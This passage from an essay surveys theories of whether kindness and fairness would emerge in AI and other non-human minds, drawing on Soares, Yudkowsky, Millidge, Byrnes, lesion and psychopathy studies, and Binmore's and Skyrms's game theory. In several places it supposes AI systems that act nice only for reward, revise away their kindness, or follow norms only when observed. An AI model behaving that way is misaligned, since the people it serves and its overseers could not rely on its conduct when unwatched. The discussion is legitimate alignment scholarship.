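Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) against a hopeful version of the cooperation-based view, in which a mind that grows up among others, and does better by treating them well, tends to come to care about them. Humans seem to support this view, since they are good at spotting partners who only pretend to care, and sociopaths have not taken over the population. Soares gives four reasons to doubt that other minds would also come to care about others.

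One argument for this view is that kindness is not the only way to win allies. Among the ancestors of humans, kind individuals left more descendants, presumably because others trusted them. But an agent could also earn trust through a long record of honesty. Software might even be able to earn it by having a mind that others can inspect or by merging completely with its allies, neither of which was possible for apes.

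Agents that adopt some of their partners' goals could also differ in how much they adopt, how long they stay patient, what kinds of cheating they notice and how they deal with fakers. Human kindness combines these traits in its own way and has its own failures, such as the tendency of power to corrupt, while a very different mind might fail in ways that nobody would think to guard against.

Empathy may also depend on a shortcut in the human brain, an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early humans needed to predict friends and rivals, and each could use their own brain as a good model of someone else's. But the brain did not fully separate imagining another person's experience from having one, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone's toe. An AI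 has no humanlike brain to reuse, so it has to learn about people from the outside, and it could learn to predict their pain accurately without having anything like pain itself.

Soares's last argument is that a mind able to revise itself might not keep its kindness. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but reaches much colder conclusions when it thinks about game theory. It might notice the conflict, side with the theory, and replace its kindness with some other tool for getting along. Reflection can also make people kinder. Someone who enjoys sneering at outsiders but has a slight doubt about it may think it over and stop, even though the enjoyment was stronger. Soares argues that small differences in how a mind settles its inner conflicts can greatly change what it ends up wanting.

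Yudkowsky and Soares add that human goodwill may be so broad because it evolved before humans were clever enough to work out their alliances explicitly. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they became social might care about relatives in exact proportion to shared genes and rely on explicit agreements with everyone else. They compare expecting an AI to be kind to expecting a robot arm to contain blood, which biological arms need and metal ones don't. Their view fits the mixed answer, in which moral conduct is like flight and moral feeling is like the sweet tooth.

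They make a similar argument about culture. Belief in a God who made all people equal helped to end slavery, and they take this as a sign that humanity's moral development was fragile. That conclusion seems hasty. History happened only once, so we can see one route to caring about everyone but can't tell how many others there were.

Replies to *Niceness is unnatural* accept much of this. One reader suggested that "contingent" was a better word than "unnatural", because kindness appears often and reliably in nature. Another reader supported shard theory, which explains an agent's values by the rewards it receives while learning. This reader argued that the origins of human kindness matter little once the design exists, and that anyone who wanted to reproduce it could ignore DNA and slow neurons. If empathy requires a mind to model others with the same circuits it uses for itself, designers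 would have to build minds that way. Byrnes similarly thinks that people who understood human drives could adapt them for a machine, but that copying them exactly would be a very bad plan, since they may depend on a human body and a human childhood.

Soares means his arguments to cover training that deliberately rewards niceness, and they work well there because a learner can earn rewards for nice behaviour without becoming nice. They are weaker when a designer knows which mechanism produces caring and builds it directly, though nobody currently has that knowledge.

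The shard theorist also questioned the argument about reflection, because an agent that already values kindness, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid revisions that would destroy it. The risk of losing kindness is greatest before the agent has come to approve of valuing it. Another reader asked what standard a mind would use to choose between its own final goals. If kindness is one of them, giving it up changes the mind's values, and a wish to be consistent doesn't by itself determine which value to give up.

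It is also unclear how much the details matter. One reader noted that people care about animals, whose wishes differ greatly from their own, so kindness might amount to something simple, such as helping others do what they want. Another reader objected that the easiest way to make people more capable might be to change them so much that they no longer wanted the same things. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* recounts that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued against Soares that AI could plausibly be at least somewhat nice, in the way that humans are somewhat nice to animals.

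Soares and Yudkowsky make a good case that intelligence and social life do not guarantee kindness, but they do not establish how rare kindness would be. Listing other ways to solve a problem gives little evidence of how often minds would find each one, and their argument about empathy depends on a guess about the human brain that other researchers dispute.

### Does empathy come free with learning?

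If empathy is an accident of how minds model one another, it might be common. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it should arise in many learners, including some whose basic rewards are entirely selfish.

A brain has to learn to predict how rewarding situations will be, including ones it has never met, because it can't experience them all. An efficient brain will use much the same concept for its own pain as for somebody else's, because separate concepts would take twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. A predictor that has learned that pain is bad will therefore tend to treat other people's pain as bad too.

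A toy learner illustrates the argument. Suppose it predicts reward by adding two weights: *w*, which counts whenever anyone eats chocolate, and *u*, which counts only when the learner itself does. Both start at 0, and each prediction error changes the weights in use by equal amounts. If eating chocolate always gives the learner a reward of 1, the weights settle at ½ each. The first time it sees someone else eating chocolate, it predicts a reward of ½, though nobody designed it to treat other people's pleasures as rewarding.

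In a comment on Millidge's post, Byrnes used the chocolate example to point out that the learner corrects itself after seeing the other person eat. It expected ½ but tasted nothing and received 0, so it lowers *w*. If each correction removes a fifth of the error, ten sightings in a row bring *w* down to about 0.05. With more experience of both eating chocolate and seeing others eat it, *w* goes to 0 and *u* to 1, and the learner values only its own chocolate.

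Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, makes the same point with tofu and feta. They look alike, and a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta until tasting it. Adults easily keep their feelings about the two foods separate. The difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it is at least as obvious. Byrnes accepts that the concepts continue to overlap, so that thinking about a friend's happiness involves some of the same brain activity as being happy, but he denies that the overlap alone would keep anyone motivated to make the friend happy.

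Adults do feel empathy, so Byrnes thinks something must protect it from correction. In 2023 he suggested that the brain detects when a thought concerns someone else's feelings and then withholds the error signal. In the toy example, *w* would stay at ½. Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy with repeated exposure. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain may pass the signal to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and returns a reward or punishment accordingly. This is close to Byrnes's own circuit. Millidge also agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the basic effect, and now presents it as something that evolution or a designer could build on.

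Overlapping concepts would produce all the behaviour Millidge cites, but so would an evolved circuit that uses those concepts. Rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive shocks, and will give up food if pressing the lever for it shocks another rat. People empathise more with those who resemble them. In a brain-recording study, Israeli and Palestinian adolescents at first responded to the pain of both groups, then suppressed their response to the other side's pain. However, one reader of Millidge's post pointed out that an animal loses almost nothing by flinching, so the flinch might survive as a harmless mistake. Giving up food is a real loss, and a selfish learner should soon stop doing it.

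Byrnes's objection also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's account. If empathy began because the brain partly confused its models of others with its model of itself, something had to stop it from learning to keep them separate. Human empathy then looks less like an accident and more like something evolution preserved for a reason, though a machine without the mechanism that preserved it would still lack empathy.

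In the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, one reader suggested that kindness might come from the environment, because a young social animal does well when those around it do well, so its own rewards could teach it to value their welfare. Byrnes answered that people drop other childhood habits as soon as circumstances change. For example, he never drove as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, and this left him with no aversion to driving as an adult.

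Matthew Barnett took the environmental view further. He argued that in a society with working laws, people rarely benefit from hurting others, and that they turn this lesson into a moral principle. Where the incentives are different, as with killing animals for meat, they acquire different principles. Byrnes replied that wearing comfortable shoes is nearly always a good idea too, yet nobody thinks wearing tight shoes is immoral. Barnett agreed that people moralise only some useful habits, and suggested that they moralise those they learn to see in moral terms, perhaps because moral commitments make them easier to trust. But this answer assumes that people readily adopt the moral attitudes of those around them, and Byrnes's theory is largely an attempt to explain why they do.

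Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about learning. Shared concepts can produce some initial sympathy, but a learner that keeps comparing its predictions with its own rewards will lose it unless some mechanism prevents this. How complex that mechanism must be is still an open question. A simple block on error signals might appear in many kinds of mind, or be easy to add, while a circuit that depends on eye contact, bodily arousal and a sense of friend and enemy would be much more particular to animals like us. To investigate, researchers could train artificial agents on purely selfish rewards, in a world where they can see one another gain and lose, and measure how long any concern for the others lasts.

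### Damage to the machinery

If caring about others is separate from knowing right from wrong, an injury should be able to damage one without destroying the other. Much of the evidence comes from people with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that plays a large part in social emotion.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six people with damage to the prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. These patients were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several, even by pushing a man in front of a trolley. Their general moral knowledge was intact. A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that such patients usually judge other moral problems normally, including whether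 to cheat on taxes. When a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands, they decide faster than other people and show weaker skin responses, a sign of reduced emotion.

A natural explanation is that these patients know the rules but don't feel the horror that makes most people reject the push, though other findings complicate this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with this kind of damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, which doesn't suggest a lack of emotion. They also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and overlook intentions, so their moral judgement is not fully intact. Moral judgement also depends on other parts of the brain. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during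 Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagining scenes. These patients approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal.

Hypothetical dilemmas also reveal little about what people would actually do for others. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) measured people's willingness to help directly, comparing 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. In each round, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn two to ten credits. The credits were worth real money, which went to the participant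 in half the rounds and to an anonymous stranger in the other half.

The patients with ventromedial damage worked about as hard for themselves as everyone else did, but they earned 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people did and 24% fewer than the other patients. Their odds of choosing to work for the stranger were about a third of healthy people's. They also squeezed less hard when the stranger would benefit. Damage near the midline was associated with less helpfulness, and damage further to the side with more.

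This is good evidence that the brain handles motivation to help others at least partly separately from motivation to help oneself, since a general loss of energy or interest in money would have reduced both. It is weaker evidence for an innate drive. The ventromedial area is part of the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning system. He places the drives themselves in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But he guesses that some of the predictors that pick up other people's feelings lie in or near the ventromedial area, so he would expect damage there to reduce kindness. Millidge would too, because he places learned predictions of reward in neighbouring circuits. So would someone who thinks people learn kindness entirely from their upbringing, since the brain has to store learned motives somewhere too.

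Injuries early in life might help separate these possibilities. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this part of the brain before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. That suggests people need the area to acquire moral motives as well as to act on them. But the same patients are insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, so they may have trouble learning from punishment of any kind.

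### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy tend to be callous, impulsive and free of remorse, and many writers describe them as knowing right from wrong but not caring. If they lacked moral knowledge, they should do badly on tests of moral judgement. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found only a small relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in what they would choose to do in a dilemma but not in how they judged it.

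Some studies suggest why psychopathy has a small relation to moral judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but barely affected judgements about physically hurting them. This fits the theory that sympathy helps to form moral judgements. Everyone learns that hitting is wrong, but people who do not respond to others' fear may have less sense of why it is wrong to cause it.

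Trolley problems can be misleading here, because a person might approve of the push out of concern for the five or out of indifference to the one. Newer experiments vary the dilemmas to separate concern for consequences, respect for moral norms and a preference for doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that people with more psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to norms. Only some studies found that they also give less weight to consequences. So psychopathy doesn't seem to make people more concerned with the greater good. Their moral judgements aren't entirely normal either, though they may know a norm and still give it little weight.

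"They know but do not care" is therefore a reasonable but oversimplified summary of much of the evidence. Many of these studies measured psychopathic traits in ordinary volunteers, who may differ from people with a clinical diagnosis. Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* pools a small number of imaging studies, excludes those that looked only at selected brain regions, and describes its findings as preliminary.

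The causes of psychopathy are equally uncertain. Byrnes suspects that it begins with low arousal. In his formula, arousal multiplies the whole social reward, so low arousal would weaken both sympathy and the desire for approval, but not hunger. Millidge points out that psychopaths also have blunted emotions, take reckless risks and learn poorly from punishment, and concludes that they have a general problem with predicting rewards. Both accounts explain why psychopaths lack concern for others, but only Byrnes's implies that a specifically social drive exists.

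Cases of brain damage and psychopathy show that a person can understand moral rules, live among people who reward good behaviour and punish bad, and still care much less than others do. Knowledge and incentives are therefore not always enough to make humans care. But these cases can't establish that kindness requires human machinery, because a different kind of agent might not need the same parts, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump a petrol car needs.

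## Morality as a way of choosing between equilibria

Unlike theories of innate drives, which start from what one person finds rewarding, the most developed cooperation-based view starts from a group that could live by many different rules and has to settle on one. On this view, moral rules are conventions that settle the choice, like the rule of driving on the left.

### Hume's rowers and farmers

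In the *Treatise*, Hume describes two men rowing a boat. They row in time by convention, though neither has promised the other anything, and each keeps to the rhythm because the other does. Hume thinks property began the same way. One person leaves another's goods alone on the understanding that the other will do the same, and the practice grows slowly as people learn the disadvantages of breaking it.

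Hume thinks promises are also a convention, so property cannot be based on a promise to respect it. Two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart would both gain by harvesting together on both days, but the farmer who gets help first may have no reason to return it. A promise is a form of words that puts the speaker's reputation at stake, because people stop trusting anyone who uses it and then breaks their word. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, credits Hume with seeing that such exchanges don't require kindness, only that people expect to deal with each other again.

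Binmore also uses the Stag Hunt to show why talk alone is not enough. Adam and Eve can hunt a stag together or chase hares separately. They get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both chase hares. If only one hunts the stag, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to chase hares. Suppose they have always chased hares, and Adam announces that he will hunt the stag tomorrow. He would like Eve to hunt it whatever he plans to do, since that raises his payoff from 0 to 4 if he hunts it too and from 2 to 3 if he does not. Eve therefore learns nothing from his announcement unless lying would leave him worse off, as it would under a convention of promising. Without such a convention, a group can stay in an arrangement that all its members would like to leave.

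### Binmore's two games

Binmore's theory is the most ambitious modern version of Hume's account. It starts from what he calls the game of life, which covers everything people can do to and for one another and what they get as a result. The rules of this game are the laws of nature and the limits of current technology, so nobody can break them. People can and do break legal and moral codes, however, and the police officers and judges who enforce those codes are players like everyone else. A code can therefore last only if it is an equilibrium for the whole group, including its enforcers.

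Most enforcement is mild, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned away. Binmore reports that hunter-gatherers first laugh at an offender, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists.

The folk theorem implies that a great many codes could pass this test. A group could let a chief choose one, but Binmore thinks that our foraging ancestors had no chiefs and used fairness instead. He has small matters in mind, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) gives the example of a dinner party with too little of a popular dish. The guests usually divide it without discussion and agree afterwards that everyone should take a fair share, though they would struggle to say how they worked out what was fair. What counts as fair may depend on who dislikes cheese, and in the eighteenth century it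 also depended on who was a poor relation.

Binmore believes people solve such problems with a version of Rawls's original position. Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their own place in that society would be. He meant this as a way to judge a whole society's institutions. Binmore thinks the idea appeals to people because they already do something like it every day, with as little thought as they give to tying their shoelaces.

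Ken Binmore describes choosing between equilibria as a second game, the game of morals. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* explains that people can turn to it between rounds of the game of life. They bargain over which equilibrium of the game of life to follow, as if neither knew which of the two people they would turn out to be. Nothing forces them to honour the result, but they keep to it because it is an equilibrium. In practice, people seldom go through the bargaining and simply act on the agreement it would have produced.

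### Comparing one life with another

To bargain in this way, Adam must be able to say whether he would rather be himself in one situation or Eve in another. Binmore calls such comparisons empathetic preferences. Adam may not mind being naked, but he knows that Eve is modest, and he can judge that being Eve with a fig leaf is better than being Adam with an apple. He has to take her tastes into account, but he does not have to care whether she is happy. Making these comparisons requires much less than the sympathy that Hume and Byrnes describe, and an agent with no concern for others could presumably make them.

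The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a person's empathetic preferences amount to an exchange rate between units of Adam's welfare and units of Eve's. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a number called a social index. He thinks people learn these numbers unconsciously, by imitating those they admire, so the numbers vary between societies and situations.

Harsanyi and Rawls both used the original position, but Harsanyi concluded that people behind the veil would maximise total welfare, while Rawls concluded that they would protect whoever ends up worst off. Binmore thinks the answer depends on who enforces the deal. An example from his work, which Ślepowroński also uses, shows the difference. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, and if they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places matter here:

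| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| **7** | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **8** | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 52 |

Suppose first that Adam and Eve have equal social indices and that an outside authority will enforce whatever they agree on. Behind the veil, each has an even chance of being Adam or Eve. Both choose place 8 because it has the highest average gain, 26, which is Harsanyi's utilitarian result.

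Whoever turns out to be Eve gains only 16 at place 8. If no authority enforces the deal, she would do better to call for a new negotiation, in which she might become Adam. The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, points out that Binmore gives each party the right to demand such a re-run. At place 6 both gain 24, so neither would gain by trading places. Binmore argues that no outside authority existed when humans acquired a sense of fairness, and that their fairness norms are therefore egalitarian. In his view, Harsanyi and Rawls reached their conclusions by inventing a moral duty to keep the deal.

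Binmore's "egalitarian" rule can still produce unequal gains, because it makes them proportional to people's social indices. If a society gives Adam an index of 3 and Eve an index of 2, the fair choice is place 7, where they gain 30 and 20. Place 7 is also the Nash bargaining solution, since 30 × 20 is larger than 24 × 24 or 36 × 16. Binmore expects culture to adjust the indices over time until the fair result and the Nash result coincide. Fairness then gives people roughly what they could have got by hard bargaining, but faster and with fewer quarrels. He accepts this, and says fairness evolved to balance power rather than replace it.

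### From shared food to fairness

Binmore traces the original position to food sharing. A vampire bat that goes about 60 hours without blood is likely to die, and a hungry bat will beg from its roostmates. Its roostmates, even unrelated ones, sometimes regurgitate blood for it. They are much more likely to help a bat that has helped them before, so the bats in effect insure one another against hunger.

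The donation game shows how such insurance can hold without a contract. Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately, and each day one of them finds food and the other finds none, with equal chances. Sharing takes 1 unit of welfare from the lucky one and gives the unlucky one 3. Before they set out each day, a pact to share is therefore worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to each of them. The lucky one can save 1 by keeping everything, but this ends the pact and loses the 1 it was worth on each later day. If *δ* is the chance of another day together, those later days are worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so sharing is no worse than keeping everything when *δ* is at least ½.

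When Adam agrees to this pact, he does not know whether he will be lucky, so he must weigh the interests of two people he might become, a well-fed Adam and a hungry one. Bargaining in the original position only requires him to replace one of these future selves with Eve. Binmore thinks families made that step easier, because animals had already evolved to give weight to their relatives' welfare, counting a first cousin's welfare, for example, as an eighth of their own. People then began to treat some strangers as honorary relatives, perhaps by mistake. This practice lasted where it also produced an equilibrium among strangers.

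This history of small steps is plausible, but as Binmore says, ancestral social contracts leave no fossils. Sugden doubts that people need the original position to solve everyday problems. When two cars approach a crossroads, for example, the first to arrive usually goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and he considers a breach unfair because the rule is general and the breach harms him. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and to apply in new places. Binmore agrees that most norms evolve gradually through culture, but he thinks the original position captures something particular about fairness.

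Sugden's explanation is simpler and seems sufficient for the crossroads. It also explains a moral sentiment, resentment, without assuming a special mechanism for fairness, because people get angry when someone disappoints an expectation they rely on. Binmore's explanation would have an advantage if people facing a new kind of problem, with no convention to copy, still agreed on what was fair.

### Dividing a cake

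The philosopher Brian Skyrms shares Sugden's doubts about a special structure for fairness, and he has tried to show how equal division could evolve without one. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes his model. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything. Players meet at random, and strategies that win more cake become more common in the next generation, either because successful players have more offspring or because others imitate them.

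If everyone demands half, the pattern is stable. A player who asks for more gets nothing, and one who asks for less gets less. But consider a population in which half the players are modest and demand one third, while the other half are greedy and demand two thirds:

- A modest player always gets one third.
- A greedy player gets two thirds when the partner is modest, which happens half the time, and otherwise gets nothing. The average is one third.
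- A newcomer who demands half gets it only from modest partners, for an average of one quarter.

The newcomer does worse than everyone else, so fair behaviour cannot get started. The mixture also corrects itself, because if greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their average falls below one third. The population is stuck even though everyone would be better off, on average, if all demanded half. A third of the cake goes to waste, because greedy pairs get nothing and modest pairs leave some uneaten.

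In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated how often populations avoid such traps. They simulated the division of ten dimes, starting from 100,000 random mixtures of strategies. Of these, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding five dimes, and 27,469 ended with some people demanding four and others demanding six. Nearly all the rest ended in more unequal mixtures. In other versions of the game, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division.

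Equal division is therefore the most likely result, but far from certain. The percentage also depends on treating every starting mixture as equally likely, and nobody knows what mixture early humans started from. Occasional experiments will eventually free a population from a trap, but this could take an extremely long time. For a population of 10,000 stuck at demands of four and six to escape, 1,334 of those demanding six would have to switch to five at the same time.

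### Who meets whom

Skyrms found that the trap almost disappears if players meet their own type somewhat more often than they would by chance. Suppose each player meets someone of the same type one fifth of the time and a random player otherwise. Greedy players then meet each other more often, so fewer of them can persist, and the trap settles at 37.5% greedy and 62.5% modest. A newcomer who demands half meets another such player a fifth of the time and a modest player half the time. This gives the newcomer an average of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for everyone else, so fair players spread.

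D'Arms and his co-authors object that only fair players have a reason to seek out their own kind. Modest players get a third whoever they meet, and greedy players do best by avoiding each other. The arithmetic changes a good deal once each type follows its own interests:

| Who meets whom | Average for a newcomer who demands half | Average for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Players meet at random | 0.25 | 0.33 |
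| All types meet their own kind more often | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Only fair players do so | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Fair players do so, and greedy players avoid each other | 0.25 | 0.33 |

(In the last row, greedy players meet each other a fifth less often than they would by chance.) Simulations by D'Arms and colleagues are consistent with this. The trap returned when only fair players sought their own kind. When greedy players also avoided each other, the range of starting populations that led to the trap grew by about 67%, and it grew by a further 13% when being choosy reduced a player's payoff.

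Alexander and Skyrms offer a different reason why people might meet others like themselves, which is that people deal mainly with their neighbours. They ran a computer simulation with 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player bargained with the eight nearest players, then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. When the computer gave each player new random "neighbours" in every generation, the figure fell to around 69%, so the higher figure depended on fixed neighbourhoods.

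The border between a fair patch and an unfair one shows why. A player at the border who demands six dimes can collect them from at most the five neighbours on the unfair side, for a total of 30. The fair players opposite can collect five dimes each from seven of their eight neighbours, for a total of 35, and fair players further back collect 40. The fair players at the border therefore have no reason to copy the greedy player, and the fair patch grows.

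This is a good reply for populations that stay in place and learn by imitation, but it is less convincing for agents who can choose their partners or calculate their best strategy. D'Arms and his co-authors had already pointed out that a rational player surrounded by modest people would demand more rather than copy them.

Barrett (1999) questions whether demanding half has much to do with justice. Many people think that someone who needs a resource more, or who worked harder to produce it, should get more of it. The cake model leaves out need and effort by design, so at most it explains a norm for cases where nobody has a special claim. The model also produces only demands, so a population of players that felt nothing would reach the same result.

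### Labels and lasting unfairness

In Skyrms's model, players cannot tell each other apart. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) gives agents labels with no importance of their own, like brown or blue eyes. Each agent can demand 30%, 50% or 70% of the goods. It remembers what recent opponents demanded and usually makes the best response, but sometimes chooses at random. If blue-eyed agents happen to demand more for a while, others come to expect this and demand less from them, so blue-eyed agents do best to keep demanding more.

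Labels make unfair division less wasteful. In the mixture of greedy and modest players, pairs waste cake because neither player knows what the other will demand. If blues take two thirds and reds take one third when they meet, they waste nothing. A red who demands half from a blue gets nothing, so no red gains by resisting alone. Averaged over the two groups, players get as much cake as they would under equal division, but blues get more than reds.

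Equal sharing is still the more stable norm over a very long time, but reaching it may take longer than a human lifetime. In the model, the time needed to escape other patterns of behavior grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Even without labels, a group of ten agents that remembered 13 past encounters and chose at random 10% of the time took more than 100,000 rounds on average to move from constant disputes to equal sharing.

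The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2025), who has studied many models of this type, writes that they do not generally predict fairness, and that unfairness requires only social categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning. In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, including O'Connor, gave one group more power in the form of a better outside option, and found that this group more often ended up with the larger share. They also found that unfair conventions became less stable when agents could copy the other group's label or could not read labels accurately, because an unfair rule needs reliable labels.

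These results do not refute the view that morality consists of conventions, since human societies have had plenty of rules like the ones in the models, including inheritance by the eldest son and segregated seating on buses. But they are a problem for the claim that conventions explain the moral sentiments. If people resented only breaches of the local convention, they would have been angry at a black passenger who sat in the front of a segregated bus, but not at the segregation. Many people resented the segregation itself, so they were judging a stable convention by some other standard.

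Binmore's original position could supply such a standard, since someone who might turn out to be either passenger would not choose that rule. However, his social indices come from the same society as the rule, and may already give one passenger less weight. Unless the indices change before the convention does, his theory cannot explain why people criticise the convention as unfair.

### Why have a sense of justice?

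In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) accepts much of Binmore's theory but finds a tension in it. Binmore assumes that people keep to the rules mainly because others are watching. He says foragers hoard food in secret when they think they can get away with it. Seabright argues that if our ancestors watched each other closely enough to enforce any agreement, they could have bargained over the terms directly, and a person with a sense of justice would have lost out to a tougher bargainer. If they watched each other less closely, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone, and many forms of cooperation would have collapsed.

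One possible reply is that bargaining takes time even when everybody can see everything. Two people in a doorway would lose more by negotiating than either could win. Ślepowroński describes Binmore's fairness as a shortcut for such situations, which could have evolved before language. This is a reasonable answer to the first half of the dilemma, at least for small matters, but it doesn't address the second half, because a shortcut for choosing a rule gives people no reason to follow that rule when they are alone with a store of honey.

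Seabright's own solution is that humans evolved a genuine tendency to repay kindness and punish cheating, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Even a little of this tendency could have a large effect, because selfish people would behave well to gain the trust of those who have it. A sense of justice might then have developed as people thought about how best to repay one another. If someone fed me when I was hungry, the best time to return the favour is when they are hungry, and I have to imagine being in their position to know when that is.

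Binmore regards unselfish motives as too weak and unreliable to support a society. He points out that nearly all laboratory subjects stop cooperating after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, of which the donation game is one version, for money about ten times. Seabright replies that this happens less in other games, such as the ultimatum game. Partner choice may explain how the motives Seabright describes could have evolved.

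The woman who returns a wallet on an empty street is a difficult case for Binmore. He suggests that her honesty might be a habit that suits repeated dealings and continues outside them. Similarly, the biologist Konrad Lorenz once saw a young jackdaw go through all the motions of a bath on a marble-topped table, which happened to trigger a behaviour that is useful in water. But a habit that makes people give up cash when nobody is looking is very close to an intrinsic motive. To explain why it persists, Binmore would need an account of the mind as well as of the game.

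### Outcomes and how they come about

Hauser and his co-authors offered what they called a friendly amendment to Binmore's theory, which is about who ends up with what. They added that moral judgements also depend on how the result came about. When someone dies, people want to know who caused it, how, and why. People judge the trolley cases of Ned and Oscar differently, even though the outcome is the same.

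A defender of conventions can answer part of this. The convention "first to arrive goes first" is already a rule about process. People who cooperate repeatedly also have good reason to distinguish a partner who cheats from one who makes a mistake, because the difference helps predict what the partner will do next. Groups could therefore settle on rules that excuse accidents. It is harder to see why a convention would distinguish killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect, when both acts are deliberate and both save five lives. The social view has no specific explanation of that pattern, though the explanations from moral grammar and general learning are unproven.

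### What other agents would settle on

Suppose that agents of some other kind want different things, deal with each other repeatedly, and can remember how others behaved. The social view predicts that they will develop norms for dividing goods and taking turns, even if they have no innate drive towards kindness, but these norms need not match ours. Binmore says that vampire bats and humans each have their own way of sharing, and that humans call theirs fairness. He thinks that if human evolution had gone differently, some other way of sharing would seem just as well founded.

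Equal division has an advantage among agents who are all alike, since it is the only demand that a whole population can stably share. Agents that differ in power, or carry visible labels such as the name of their maker, could easily settle on an unequal division. An agent that joins an existing human society does best to follow the local convention, however arbitrary, just as a foreign driver in Britain does best to drive on the left. It loses this reason to conform when nobody can observe it or when it has nothing to lose from other people's disapproval.

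Binmore thinks that human fairness is only partly a convention. He believes that evolution built the procedure of the original position into human beings, while culture supplies the social indices, much as people might share an innate grammar but speak different languages. On this point he is closer to the moral grammarians than to Sugden or Skyrms. If he is right, other agents would also have to choose between equilibria but might lack the human way of doing so. They could take turns in order of serial number or defer to the strongest, without imagining themselves in another's place.

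## How cooperation could select for real moral feeling

Binmore's theory struggles to explain why people stay honest when nobody is looking, because it describes the game they play and leaves out most of their psychology. Several biologists and economists have tried to fill that gap by arguing that people have moral sentiments because cooperation benefits them and the sentiments make them good at cooperating. These researchers disagree about what agents must be like for this to happen, and therefore about which other agents would develop anything like guilt or a sense of fairness.

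### Feelings that keep an exchange going

The biologist Robert Trivers began this line of thought in 1971 with the theory of reciprocal altruism, according to which animals help those that are likely to help them later. Trivers argued that in humans the theory also explains many of the feelings involved in helping. Sympathy directs help to people in serious trouble, for whom a small sacrifice does a lot of good. In the donation game, these would be the cases where *b* is large compared with *c*. Gratitude makes people return help, and return more when the help was worth more. Indignation stops a generous person from continuing to help a cheat, and guilt makes a cheat pay something back before the other person stops helping them.

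Guilt can benefit the person who feels it. Suppose two people have given to each other in every round so far, and one of them now refuses. After each round, there is a 90% chance of another. If the partner walks away for good, the offender loses about nine more rounds at 2 units each, or 18 units. If guilt drove the offender to hand over 3 units in compensation, the offender would be better off, provided the partner accepted it.

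Game models contain players, strategies and payoffs, but no feelings. If making amends is advantageous, selection would equally favour anything that causes people to do it, including guilt and cold calculation. The usual inference, that selection favours guilt because guilt causes people to make amends, therefore doesn't explain why selection would favour guilt over the alternatives.

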